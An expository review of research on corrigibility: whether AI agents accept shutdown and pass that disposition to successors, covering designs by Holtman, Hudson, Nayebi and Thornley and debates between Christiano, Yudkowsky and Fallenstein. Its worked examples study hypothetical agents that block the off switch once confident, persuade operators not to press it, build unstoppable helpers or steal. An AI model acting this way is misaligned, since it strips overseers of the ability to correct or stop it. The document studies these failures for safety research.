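Christiano then argues that approximate corrigibility tends to repair itself, which he compares to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if those are a distorted copy of the overseer's, the distortion will persist or get worse. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it is slightly wrong about what those are, it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better, so every generation has a motive to make the next one more corrigible.

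Some mistakes would still be impossible to correct. One commenter compared a corrigible agent to a space probe that reprograms itself when it receives the right radio message. Engineers can change the language in which the probe accepts commands. They can replace an awkward language later with some trouble, but if they upload one that doesn't work, the probe won't respond to anything they send afterwards.

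Christiano expects the likely mistakes to be recoverable, because deference is easy to learn. A machine needn't know much about people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them. Noticing that a plan would mislead somebody is easier than devising such a plan, and a smarter agent should be better at predicting its overseer's objections. Christiano admits that the argument is "not at all formal", and that there are undoubtedly some small changes to a mind that it would not recover from.

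### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms wants designers to make corrigibility the agent's only goal. *0. CAST*, the 2024 overview of this proposal (short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target"), advises against training for corrigibility as one desirable property among many. Any other goal gives the agent reasons to avoid shutdown, and these could overwhelm its corrigibility. Harms in effect drops requirement 5 from the 2015 list, which removes its conflict with requirement 4.

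Harms describes the intended agent through short stories. In one, its owner tells it to copy itself so that it can build a chip factory faster. It hesitates, because a mistake in a new agent could have unforeseen consequences. When the owner insists, it makes the copies and tests each one for corrigibility towards the owner, because a copy that the owner couldn't correct would defeat the agent's only purpose.

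An agent with this goal has the usual incentive to preserve it, which helps the designers. That incentive might work too well, because an agent that wanted people to have as much power over it as possible in the long run would refuse an order to become incorrigible. The agent in the stories instead gives its owner a warning, then puts the owner's present instructions ahead of long-term considerations. It is also indifferent to everyone's welfare, as Harms acknowledges. In another story, it finds a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers while looking for ways to make money, and doesn't mention the treatment because it sees no profit in it.

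Harms also tried to define the goal mathematically, as a measure of how much power people have to get what they value. The measure subtracted one expected value from another. In 2025 Harms reported that an agent could score well by making the world terrible whenever people's actions matched their values, which they nearly always do. The problem again came from subtracting something people value. Harms withdrew the formula but still thinks corrigibility is the right target.

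### Errors the agent would not want to fix

Yudkowsky doubts that deference is easy to learn or likely to last, and compares it to a belief that 51 is prime. A very intelligent mind could perhaps keep that belief as it improved itself. But almost everything else it learned would count against the belief, and trainers would struggle to produce such a mind from examples. In his view, most ways of thinking about goals likewise lead away from deference. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that the difficulty grows as AI systems get smarter, although the point of corrigibility is that it should hold up in new situations and at new levels of ability.

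Christiano replied that training continues on whatever the agent encounters, so the plan doesn't rely on corrigibility carrying over from familiar situations to new ones. How much larger a model has to be to behave corrigibly on every input, as well as do its job, is what matters.

In Christiano's capability amplification plan, many copies of the current agent work as a team that is more capable than any one of them, and the team then trains a successor. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) presents Yudkowsky's objections with Christiano's replies. The main objection is that a team of well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning as a whole. If good people each operate one small part of a computer, and none of them understands the program, their goodness has no effect on what it does. Christiano agreed, but said the case for the plan had never been that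 good parts make a good whole. In his view, harmful behaviour comes from particular pressures in a system, and the plan aims to combine the copies without adding such pressures. Whether that is possible depends on how far difficult thinking can be broken into small pieces, which Christiano hoped to settle by experiment.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is much easier to check that a successor does a job than to check that it does *only* that job. For example, anyone can test whether a program solves Rubik's cubes, but it is harder to establish that the program isn't also using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Christiano's answer is to have a smarter overseer that can inspect the successor's reasoning, and to search for situations in which the successor would behave badly.

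This answer partly avoids the problem that tiling theory addresses. The team is supposed to be more capable than the successor it trains, so it may be able to inspect what a weaker builder would have to trust. But every team then has to be good at inspection. Another critic observed that a checker may be reliable on average and still fail on the one successor that matters, so each generation must also pass on the ability to detect faults. Christiano proposed testing the current successor repeatedly, so that a checker that failed on it would also do badly on average. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely, though Dai uses the word slightly differently from Christiano.

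Harms has since accepted a further objection to self-repair. An agent may behave almost corrigibly but have a design that can't get any closer to full corrigibility. The next improvement would then require a largely new mind, which would create a new risk of losing corrigibility altogether.

The dispute depends on whether the agent's likely errors leave its wish for correction intact. If an agent misjudges how quickly its operator wants the machines to halt, it would welcome being told, and its successors will do better. But if it takes "what the operator wants" to mean whatever the operator says after hearing the agent's advice, it will see nothing wrong with talking the operator out of pressing the button. If it then builds a successor to correct its mistakes, it will judge the successor by the same faulty standard. Christiano's argument gives a corrigible builder a motive to build corrigible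 successors, which utility indifference does not, but it doesn't show that errors of the second kind are rare. That seems to depend on how people make the first agent, and no theorem about self-modification settles it.

### Trusting the person at the button

Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility as an AI system's trust in a person. When somebody approaches the system intending to change it or shut it down, it should have no wish to encourage, prevent or otherwise manipulate them. They don't prove a theorem about this, but their definition of trust suggests what one would have to show. Let a be any plan that would make the person choose h. For every such plan,

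E[u | a, and the person chooses h] ≤ max<sub>x</sub> E[u | x, and the person decides freely],

where x ranges over plans that leave the person alone. In words, nothing that the system could force or talk the person into looks better to it than letting them decide.

In the theorem for UDT 1.0, the agent trusts its other decisions because it knows it will make them with the same goal and the same probabilities. A person has different aims, knows different things and makes mistakes, so the agent needs another reason to trust a person.

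One possible reason for a system to accept correction is that the person knows something it doesn't. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI whose real goal is written down in a sealed envelope. The AI guesses that the goal is to make paperclips and starts making them, but it stops when you tell it that the envelope contains a different goal.

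This basis for corrigibility can fail once the system is sure enough of its goal. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if the system has guessed its goal correctly and −200 if it hasn't, while shutting down is worth 0. The person always presses the button if the guess is wrong, and presses it by mistake 5 per cent of the time if the guess is right. A system that is 90 per cent sure of its guess expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 if it blocks the button and 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 if it doesn't, so it lets the person decide. Once it has learned enough to be 99.9 per cent sure, it expects 9.79 if it blocks the button and 9.49 if it doesn't, so it blocks the button.

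Yudkowsky's objection from "fully updated deference" is that a system that defers only in order to learn will stop deferring when it has little left to learn. If its confidence is misplaced, it stops just when people most need to correct it. Christiano makes a similar complaint about agents that are corrigible only as a means to an end, since a slight difference in values can make such an agent and its overseer adversaries. A useful theorem would therefore have to show that trust survives further learning, even when the system thinks the person is about to make a mistake.

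It would also need a definition of manipulation, because almost anything a system tells people affects what they decide. If the set of possible modifications includes every remark, the system can say almost nothing, but if the set leaves out persuasion, the system can talk the operator out of pressing the button and still count as trusting.

Even then, the theorem would cover the person's decision but not what follows from it. In the construction project, the indifferent agent had no incentive to change the chance of a press, yet its machines ignored the button. Guaranteeing corrigible successors would require a further result about AIs building other AIs, in which the builder strictly prefers successors that trust the same people and obey the button when somebody presses it.

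## Which designs are proved to pass corrigibility on?

Utility indifference does not pass corrigibility on to successors because it fully compensates the agent for a bad shutdown, so the agent has no reason to make sure that the machines it builds can be shut down. Four later designs are meant to do better. Three have theorems that mention successors, but each theorem assumes part of what a tiling theorem would have to prove.

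### Compensation that a bad successor forfeits

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) keeps the idea of compensation but changes how the agent calculates it. In its running example, an agent in charge of a car factory builds ten cars per time step. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one, but once people press a button to stop petrol production, it loses 2 points for each new petrol car. People will press the button at the end of step 6 by default, but an agent without a safety measure builds nine cars instead of ten and uses the spare capacity to lobby for a later press.

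In Holtman's design, the agent follows a normal reward function R<sub>N</sub> before the press and a shutdown reward function R<sub>S</sub> after it. At the moment of the press, it also receives a single payment of

V(R<sub>N</sub>) − V(R<sub>S</sub>),

where V(R) is the total reward that an agent maximising R could collect from that point on. If the agent then maximises R<sub>S</sub>, it earns V(R<sub>S</sub>), which cancels the second term. It ends up with V(R<sub>N</sub>), exactly what it would have earned without a press, so it stops lobbying. The payment depends on the actual state of the world when the press comes. This also removes the fault that led the 2015 agent to build an arm that pressed the button whenever a coin landed tails.

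Holtman's model of the world includes the agent's reward function, which the agent's actions can change, so a modified agent counts as a successor. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, the agent judges the future by its present reward function. Suppose there is some chance of a press, and the agent can choose between two actions that are identical except that one alters R<sub>S</sub> enough to change what the successor would do after a press. Holtman proves that the agent strictly prefers the action that leaves R<sub>S</sub> unchanged.

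This is because the payment subtracts what an unaltered shutdown agent would have earned. If an unaltered agent would have earned 50 points and the altered successor earns only 30 by the original R<sub>S</sub>, the agent is 20 points short. In simulations, the agent was indifferent to raising the reward for petrol cars after the press from −2 to 0.5, since electric cars would still earn more and its behaviour would stay the same. It refused to raise the reward to 1 or above. This result is stronger than the theorems for updateless agents, which show only that an agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself.

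The result is different for separate helpers, because the model treats them like any other physical process. A helper that nobody can stop is already part of the world when the button is pressed. It lowers by the same amount both the agent's reward after the press and the V(R<sub>S</sub>) that the payment subtracts, so the agent loses nothing. When the simulated agent could add a second petrol line, it was indifferent to whether the line would obey a stop signal.

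Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any state before the press from which a shutdown agent could earn less than 5 points. After a press, an unstoppable second line would lose 20 points a step, while the main line could earn only 10 from electric cars. With the penalty, the agent builds the line that obeys the signal.

The penalty works only for harm that R<sub>S</sub> measures. In this example R<sub>S</sub> counts finished cars, so the agent loses no points for a helper that makes only petrol engines, and has no reason to give it a stop function. Holtman expects that an advanced agent will want helpers it can stop anyway, because it can't be sure which tasks it will need them for later. That is plausible for many helpers, but it is an assumption, and Holtman's conclusion that the design meets the 2015 requirement on successors depends on it. Penalizing every unstoppable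 helper would require a definition of "helper", a difficulty that any hereditary rule faces.

The proofs also assume that the world isn't too hostile, meaning that at every point, one of the agent's best actions leaves its reward function intact. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it gives up the compensation payment. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its own reward function, the agent doesn't accept until the offer reaches 5,006 cars. But the penalty also makes the agent easy to blackmail, since it has reason to give in to even an unconvincing threat to change the function.

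Another assumption is that the rest of the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent contains. Otherwise the agent has an incentive for what Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. It could build a device that would wreck the factory only if it detected a pure shutdown agent. The device does no damage, because no such agent ever exists, but it lowers V(R<sub>S</sub>) and so raises the agent's compensating reward. Holtman gives a modified design that removes this incentive.

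### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts by making it easy for an agent to refuse correction. Every action comes in two versions, one that rejects any update sent while the agent is acting and one that accepts it. An update may be a new goal or a shutdown. Since the agent can reject updates without effort or penalty, it has no reason to cut wires or deceive its operators to avoid them.

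The designers then replace the agent's original goal with a new one. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a, rejecting updates) + δ if it accepts updates, and
Q(s, a, rejecting updates) if it rejects them.

Q is the agent's own prediction of the total discounted reward, measured by its original goal, if it takes the action, rejects updates and keeps pursuing that goal. The agent receives Q whether it accepts or rejects updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts. The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent cares only about this immediate reward. It can still make long-term plans because the immediate reward includes Q, which predicts future reward.

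Suppose an agent can either walk straight to its target, crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first detour to press a button that disables the tile. The table uses invented values and δ = 1.

| Action | Original goal, rejecting | Original goal, accepting | New goal, rejecting | New goal, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the target | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Disable the tile first | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

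Under the original goal, the agent walks straight ahead and refuses to shut down. If the designers made refusal impossible, the agent would disable the tile. Under the new goal, it walks straight ahead and accepts a shutdown, as the designers want.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, in the sense that the agent would act the same if it knew that its goal would survive every authorised update. Until the first update request, an agent with the new goal also does as well by the original goal as an agent that still had the original goal. The theorem applies to goals that don't include their own survival as an end in itself. It also requires that blocking an update by other means leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise the agent may block it for no reason.

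This doesn't yet protect against bad successors. In the register example, a helper that ignores the operator's flag earned $20 on average and one that checks it earned $18, so an agent that chooses by Q would build the one that ignores it. There also seems to be a tie when the agent considers editing itself. Q is calculated as if the agent will pursue its original goal from now on, even if it actually keeps the new one, so changing back to the original goal scores the same as leaving itself alone. Hudson proves that the agent never gains by changing its goal, partly because the payment arrives before any change takes effect, but that result doesn't break a tie.

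To handle successors, Hudson makes the goal recursively corrigible, so that any agents the goal gives an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The designers first let the agent reject updates to all its descendants without losing any value, so that in the register example both helpers are worth $20 to it. They then penalise every action that creates an agent without recursive corrigibility. The penalty exceeds the gap between the best and worst values of Q, so any penalised action ranks below every other action. If Q runs from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 is enough. This would also settle the tie, if editing oneself counts as creating an agent.

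Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible. The proof is short because the agent never takes a forbidden action, but it assumes that the set of forbidden actions is known. Hudson leaves open what counts as creating an agent, and suggests that for now the set could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss a program the agent wrote by hand. Sorting actions correctly also requires knowing what each new agent would go on to build, which is most of the problem. The theorem's guarantee of no loss in performance is also weaker here. The comparison is with a goal that already includes the penalty, so it doesn't count any useful work the agent gives up by avoiding forbidden actions.

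Hudson tested the basic version in two simple grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross two tiles that each sent a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. Only one tile was an authorised channel, and the agent could disable either tile by pressing a button. Hudson trained five designs 64 times each. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the authorised shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, and in 92 per cent when the unauthorised tile was already off, which is about as often as the tile sent a signal. No other design got above 10 per cent. Agents that had no way to reject a shutdown learned to disable the authorised tile, in 63 and 80 per cent of runs.

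In the other grid world, the agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a supervised piece of unripe fruit usually triggered an update that replaced the agent with one that avoided unripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted the update in 95 to 98 per cent of tests, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted it in about 5 per cent. Giving the agent a large reward for each update worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful (96 per cent) but less well where it was scarce (74 per cent). Agents trained with this reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for supervised fruit. The agent couldn't build another agent in either world, so the experiments don't test the recursive version.

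### Five values in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five utility functions and has it maximise their weighted sum:

- **Deference (U<sub>1</sub>)** is 1 if the agent waits for approval before it acts, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- **Switch access (U<sub>2</sub>)** is 0 if the agent's action makes no difference to whether the off switch works, and otherwise falls as low as −1.
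- **Truthfulness (U<sub>3</sub>)** is 1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Caution (U<sub>4</sub>)** is 0 if the action leaves a range of other measures unchanged, and otherwise falls as low as −1.
- **Task reward (U<sub>5</sub>)** lies between −B and B.

The weights w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>5</sub> must decrease, and must also satisfy three conditions that stop the lower values from outvoting the higher ones:

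w<sub>1</sub> > w<sub>3</sub> + w<sub>4</sub>/2 + Bw<sub>5</sub>
w<sub>3</sub> > w<sub>4</sub>/2 + Bw<sub>5</sub>
w<sub>4</sub> > 2Bw<sub>5</sub>/|c<sub>min</sub>|

Here c<sub>min</sub> is a number between −1 and 0, in effect the mildest penalty that U<sub>4</sub> gives to an irreversible action. With B = 1, c<sub>min</sub> = −1 and weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the conditions become 7 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2, which all hold.

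For example, suppose an agent could act without approval. Doing so would lower its deference from 1 to −1, a loss of 14 points. The condition allows for gains of up to 8 points from truthfulness, 3 from caution and 2 from the task, or 13 in all, so the agent waits. (The condition leaves out U<sub>2</sub>, presumably because waiting does the switch no harm.) Nayebi proves that, in a single-round game, an agent with suitable weights always waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells the truth. However, it has to ask permission for everything it does.

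In the version with several rounds, the agent can also "spawn" other agents. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every spawned agent, and all of its descendants, to meet the same conditions. The theorem meets this requirement by assuming that the spawn action creates only agents with the same values and weights, so the agent never has to choose between a corrigible successor and some other kind. This is close to the special rule "always approve copies of yourself", except that the designers write the rule into the action. That rule wouldn't cover an agent that built a helper another way, such as by writing a program to a file, although the human could still refuse permission.

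The theorem for several rounds also has a condition that restricts it to agents that barely care about the future. For each of the three conditions on the weights, Nayebi defines a safety margin. Each margin must exceed

2Wγ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and W is the sum of the weights, with w<sub>5</sub> multiplied by B. In the example, W is 20 and the smallest margin is 14 − 13 = 1, so 40γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be below 1/41. Better weights don't help much. One of the margins is always smaller than w<sub>4</sub>, and W is always more than four times w<sub>4</sub>, from which it follows that γ must be below 1/9 whatever the weights. A reward two rounds away then counts for less than 1/81 of its value.

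Such steep discounting weakens the guarantee for imperfect agents. The theorem's bound on the chance of a failure at any time multiplies the agent's error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term for each round. With the example weights, γ = 0.02 and five rounds, the bound falls below 100 per cent only if the combined error in the agent's utilities and planning is less than about 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Tětek and colleagues found the same exponential growth in the damage a slightly imperfect agent can do through its successors.

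### Accepting a correction but not asking for one

In the 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi extends the caution term to penalise the agent for changing its own values or weights, or getting anyone else to change them. This needn't make the agent resist correction, because the penalty, like the impact penalties described earlier, compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If the operators change the agent's values on their own initiative, the change would also happen if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalised for allowing it.

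The conflict comes when the agent's own action leads to the correction. Suppose it notices a mistake in its values and knows that the operators would fix it at once if told. Its values change only if it tells them. If U<sub>4</sub> is an average of two measures and w<sub>4</sub> is 3, the agent loses 3 × ½ = 1.5 points by reporting the mistake. Truthfulness doesn't make up for this, because an agent that says nothing has told no lies. Deference doesn't either, because it rewards the agent for waiting for approval but not for carrying out orders. If the operators told the agent to install new values in itself, it might therefore prefer to propose something else.

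Another measure in the caution term penalises any action that changes the probability that somebody uses the off switch. It therefore also penalises a truthful warning that would lead the operators to use it. This fits the 2015 requirement that an agent shouldn't cause anyone to use the switch, but not the broader definition of corrigibility from the same year, under which an agent should report broken safety measures and preferably help with alterations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

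### No test works for every agent

Somebody might hack an agent and overwrite its values, so it would be useful to be able to check whether any modified agent is still corrigible. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem. For any computer program P, one can design an agent that does nothing while P runs but disables its off switch if P ever stops. A checker that worked on every agent could determine whether this one will ever disable its switch, and so whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

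Nayebi takes this as a reason to make spawned agents inherit their values, but the result seems less damaging for a builder than for an inspector. A builder doesn't have to judge every possible agent, because it can reject any design it can't prove corrigible. Nayebi mentions restricting the class of agents but thinks people are unlikely to do so in practice.

Nayebi also argues that a randomised test can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps. The test can't detect an agent that waits until after those steps to misbehave. It also seems unable to distinguish zero risk from a tiny risk. For example, an agent that disables its off switch only when it receives one particular 100-digit password would almost certainly pass.

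### Indifference to the length of one's own life

In 2025, Thornley proposed changing which outcomes an agent compares. A trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent, ending when the agent receives a shutdown signal. Thornley's agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. When it has no preference, it chooses at random. Under further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, it won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another, just as someone who doesn't care which ice cream flavour a wheel lands on won't bribe the seller to bias it.

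Suppose an agent makes paperclips and its operators want to shut it down. If it lets them, it has a 90 per cent chance of a short life with 1 paperclip and a 10 per cent chance of a long one with 3. Resisting swaps the two probabilities but takes effort that would have made one paperclip, so the agent makes 0 in a short life and 2 in a long one. An ordinary maximiser resists because it expects 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length of life. Letting the operators shut it down is better in a short life (1 against 0) and in a long one (3 against 2), so it doesn't resist.

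There is no theorem about successors. Thornley aims to design agents that shut down on request and don't try to prevent or cause the request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains that this is a narrower problem than the 2015 one. Thornley does argue that bad successors are unlikely, because an exact copy of the agent is easy to make and would have the same preferences. To build a successor that resisted shutdown but kept the agent's abilities, the agent would probably need a new training process. It would then have its own alignment problem, and humans would be more likely to notice.

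This argument is about effort, and the agent's preferences seem to count against it. Suppose the agent can build a helper that obeys its operators and makes 18 paperclips on average, or one that ignores them and makes 20. The builder prefers the second helper because it makes more paperclips no matter when the builder is shut down. The builder's neutrality covers only its own shutdown signal. Thornley counts it as an advantage that such an agent will still use resources to avoid other kinds of harm, such as being hit by a car, and losing a helper appears to be another harm of this kind.

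Thornley also considers whether the agent would edit its own preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences can end up worse off after a series of trades. For example, someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of these, might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. To avoid such losses, the agent could fill in the missing preferences and so start to care how long it lives. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. This removes one motive for self-modification but doesn't rule out others.

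One of Hudson's two criticisms of the proposal is that it can reduce performance, as an example of Thornley's shows. An agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1 per cent chance of an early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Honest work therefore earns $100 on average, and theft earns $3. Thornley's agent steals anyway, because theft earns more both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it isn't ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

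Hudson's other criticism is that the agent acts as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when its chance of surviving is tiny. It wouldn't resist shutdown, but it might not cooperate much. For instance, it might spend its last minute on a project that pays off only if the command fails, when it should be handing over its work.

### Recognising a suitable successor

The four designs handle successors in quite different ways.

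| Design | How it excludes bad successors | What it takes for granted | Does the builder have to predict the successor's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman | Calculates what would happen after a press | The agent will want to be able to stop any helper whose harm R<sub>S</sub> doesn't measure | Yes |
| Hudson | Penalises a set of forbidden actions | The set is known | No, but somebody has to sort the actions |
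| Nayebi | Copies its values into every agent it spawns | Spawning is the only way to create an agent | No |
| Thornley | No test | Bad successors are harder to make than copies | No |

Of these designs, Holtman's conflicts most clearly with the Vingean principle. To calculate V, the agent must know what it and its successors would do in every state they might reach, and the simulated agent learns this by running a perfect copy of its world. Holtman expects the proofs to carry over to agents that learn to predict the world imperfectly, as long as their predictions are consistent. That extension wouldn't help a builder whose successor was much smarter.

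Hudson's Q requires less, because an agent can estimate how well a successor will do without knowing what it will do. Demski and colleagues worried about a similar assumption in their own theorem, Faith in Joint Argmax. The set of forbidden actions is harder to reconcile with the principle. To decide whether building a smarter successor belongs in that set, somebody needs a general reason to think that the successor and all its descendants will stay corrigible.

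Nayebi's agent needs no such reason, since it passes on its own values word for word. That may not be enough if the successor is smarter. A smarter successor could have the same five formulas but disagree with its predecessor about which statements are true or which actions are irreversible, and the theorem doesn't cover such disagreements.

Letting Hudson's agent decide for itself which actions to forbid wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would face the same choice as any builder with a hereditary rule. It could use a fixed test that no generation can improve, or a flexible one that runs into the Löbian obstacle.

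## Does the theory apply to systems that are trained and tested?

The designs discussed so far all start from something their designers wrote down, such as a utility function, a list of weights or a rule about proofs. Engineers build today's most capable AI systems differently, by training a neural network on huge numbers of examples, testing how it behaves, and then training it some more. No line of code in the resulting system states a goal, and the system doesn't require a proof before it acts.

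Yudkowsky and Herreshoff never said that the theory would apply to trained and tested systems. In 2013 they offered proof-based agents as a simple model for exposing difficulties, and did not predict that Gödel's theorems would stop anyone from building AI. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one defender of the work granted that solving the Löb problem might not lead to safe AI, and that whoever builds AI might solve it along the way. The model was attractive because it was exact enough for people to find where a proof breaks down.

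### Is good judgement enough?

Christiano doubted that the problem needed its own research programme. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent A that wants what we want and can estimate any quantity as well as we can. If A is considering building B, it can also estimate the value of a world with B in it. A won't predictably overestimate or underestimate that value, so it will give B's existence the right weight. A human-level reasoner would then handle successors as it handles any other decision, and people could leave the problem to it.

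People also have no axiom that their own beliefs are true. They trust themselves as far as their record supports. Christiano proposes that a machine treat its own judgement like a wise colleague's opinion, as strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh.

The usual reason for demanding more is that the chain is long. Fallenstein imagined a mind that makes billions of small changes to itself. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the mind would almost certainly go wrong, so only proofs seemed to offer enough certainty. Christiano thinks "billions" is misleading. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system almost 14 times as efficient, and by then its design ability has made the earlier work obsolete. If each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, there is a 99 per cent chance that all ten succeed. Older versions can also monitor newer ones,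 and an unforeseen situation is unlikely to defeat several different monitoring systems at once.

In a reply, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein conceded much of this. Ten or twenty such improvements would have a good chance of going well if the first agent was the right one, with a clean design that its makers understood, and each version checked its successor's reasoning for thoughts like "let's deceive my predecessor". But Fallenstein questioned how anyone could know they had the right first agent. Yudkowsky had suggested that if a system proved fifty interesting theorems and top mathematicians found the proofs correct and insightful, it could probably be relied on to preserve its goals through an intelligence explosion. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems doesn't exercise all the reasoning such a system needs. People can't follow in detail how it judges agents three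 levels down that are designing agents of their own, or run a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many go well. A bad idea might also be so rare that it appears only when a smarter successor prompts it.

Fallenstein wanted something like formal proof only where a mistake would be catastrophic. For instance, an AI writing a database system could choose algorithms by uncertain reasoning and then check rigorously that the finished program meets its specification.

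Christiano's argument seems right about goals, but it assumes its conclusion about corrigibility and limited optimisation. Its agent A shares our preferences, which presumably include wanting successors that we can switch off. An agent that wants only the $20 in the register example gets more of what it wants from a successor without the flag rule, so better judgement makes it more likely to drop that safeguard.

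### A top level that never changes

Designers could avoid the Löbian obstacle by putting the part of an agent that approves replacements out of the agent's own reach.

Fallenstein's example is Milawa, a theorem prover that starts with a small program for checking proofs. A user can swap in a new checker that accepts proofs in a more powerful language, given a proof that every theorem the new checker accepts has some proof the old one would accept. Because the code that carries out the swap never changes, the user doesn't have to prove anything about what happens when somebody later replaces the new checker, and Löb's theorem never comes up.

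Fallenstein thought a small protected layer that only humans can modify would probably be enough for an AI that helps programmers with low-level tasks. The layer looked much less adequate for an AI that acts in the world, because it relies on the same boundary between agent and environment that the robot arm bypassed in the earlier example.

Most machine learning already has a fixed level of this kind, because the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights by a rule that the weights can't change. When Demski called for collaborators in 2024, a commenter suggested assuming a fixed level in the learning algorithm, since this might make safety easier to prove and the system could still become very powerful. Demski answered that nobody knows how to rule out that such a system contains inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. Showing what the system would eventually converge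 to doesn't help much, because convergence takes too long in any interesting case.

A language model can't rewrite the rule that trained it, but if it has access to a computer, it can write another program and run it. The fixed level protects the training rule but doesn't constrain what the trained system builds.

### One chance in ten

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, quantified similar doubts about MIRI's whole programme on the theory of reliable agents, which included Vingean reflection. Dewey gave the programme about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI if the theory matured and little other alignment research took place. Allowing for the other research that people were likely to do, Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10 per cent.

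Dewey had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning, such as AIXI, had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Few AI researchers outside MIRI had taken up the work. Training systems to reason from human examples and feedback looked more promising to Dewey, and suited the systems people were already building. He still favoured funding some of the theory, partly because hardly anyone else would fund it.

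Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or proven safe. It worried about choices that look small early on and are very hard to undo. Soares compared them to a decision made in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing the string's length. That decision was still causing security holes decades later. Soares thought basic theory like Shannon's and Turing's would help designers recognise such choices, even if no machine ever implemented it exactly.

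Dewey's forecast about the machines has held up well, since the leading systems learn from human data and nobody describes them with MIRI's formalisms. The theorists have also changed their approach. Demski said in 2024 that the Löbian approach was no longer interesting, because proving a safety condition for every action seemed a worse plan than proving properties of the system as a whole. He and his colleagues followed the whole-system plan in the expected-utility theorems they published in 2025 and in their 2026 extension, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*.

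Hardly anyone now claims that real agents will act only on proofs. People still disagree about whether trust between agents needs a theory, or whether engineers can simply measure what they care about in each new system. Demski argues that theory matters even if self-modification is rare, because if a system would remove its safeguards given the chance, its operators are in effect fighting it and have to keep denying it the chance.

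### Replacing proofs with test scores

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but judge each change by its results on coding tests because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For example, a new testing tool might help one language model and confuse another. Even a perfect theorem prover probably wouldn't change this, because nobody has axioms that describe how a language model will respond to a new tool.

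The thing that rewrites itself is a coding agent, made up of a language model and some Python code that supplies its tools, its instructions and its way of working. The model stays frozen and only the Python code changes. Each round goes like this:

1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scorers with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent looks through the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
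3. The outer program tries the new agent on ten tasks and discards it if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code.
4. It tests the survivors on 50 more tasks, and the strongest on 200 in all, then adds them to the archive.

The experiment began with one simple agent and ran for 80 rounds over about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These 2025 results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the rewriting. The improvements carried over to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original code solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5 per cent. Progress was slower when the researchers kept the editing agent fixed, or when they threw away the archive and always built on the latest version.

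In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent agent writes the change, and an outer program that no agent can edit decides whether to keep it. In the terms of tiling theory, no agent approves a successor, and the system is a working example of a fixed top level. The outer program discards any agent that can't edit code, so every agent in the archive has that ability, and it is the only hereditary property the program enforces.

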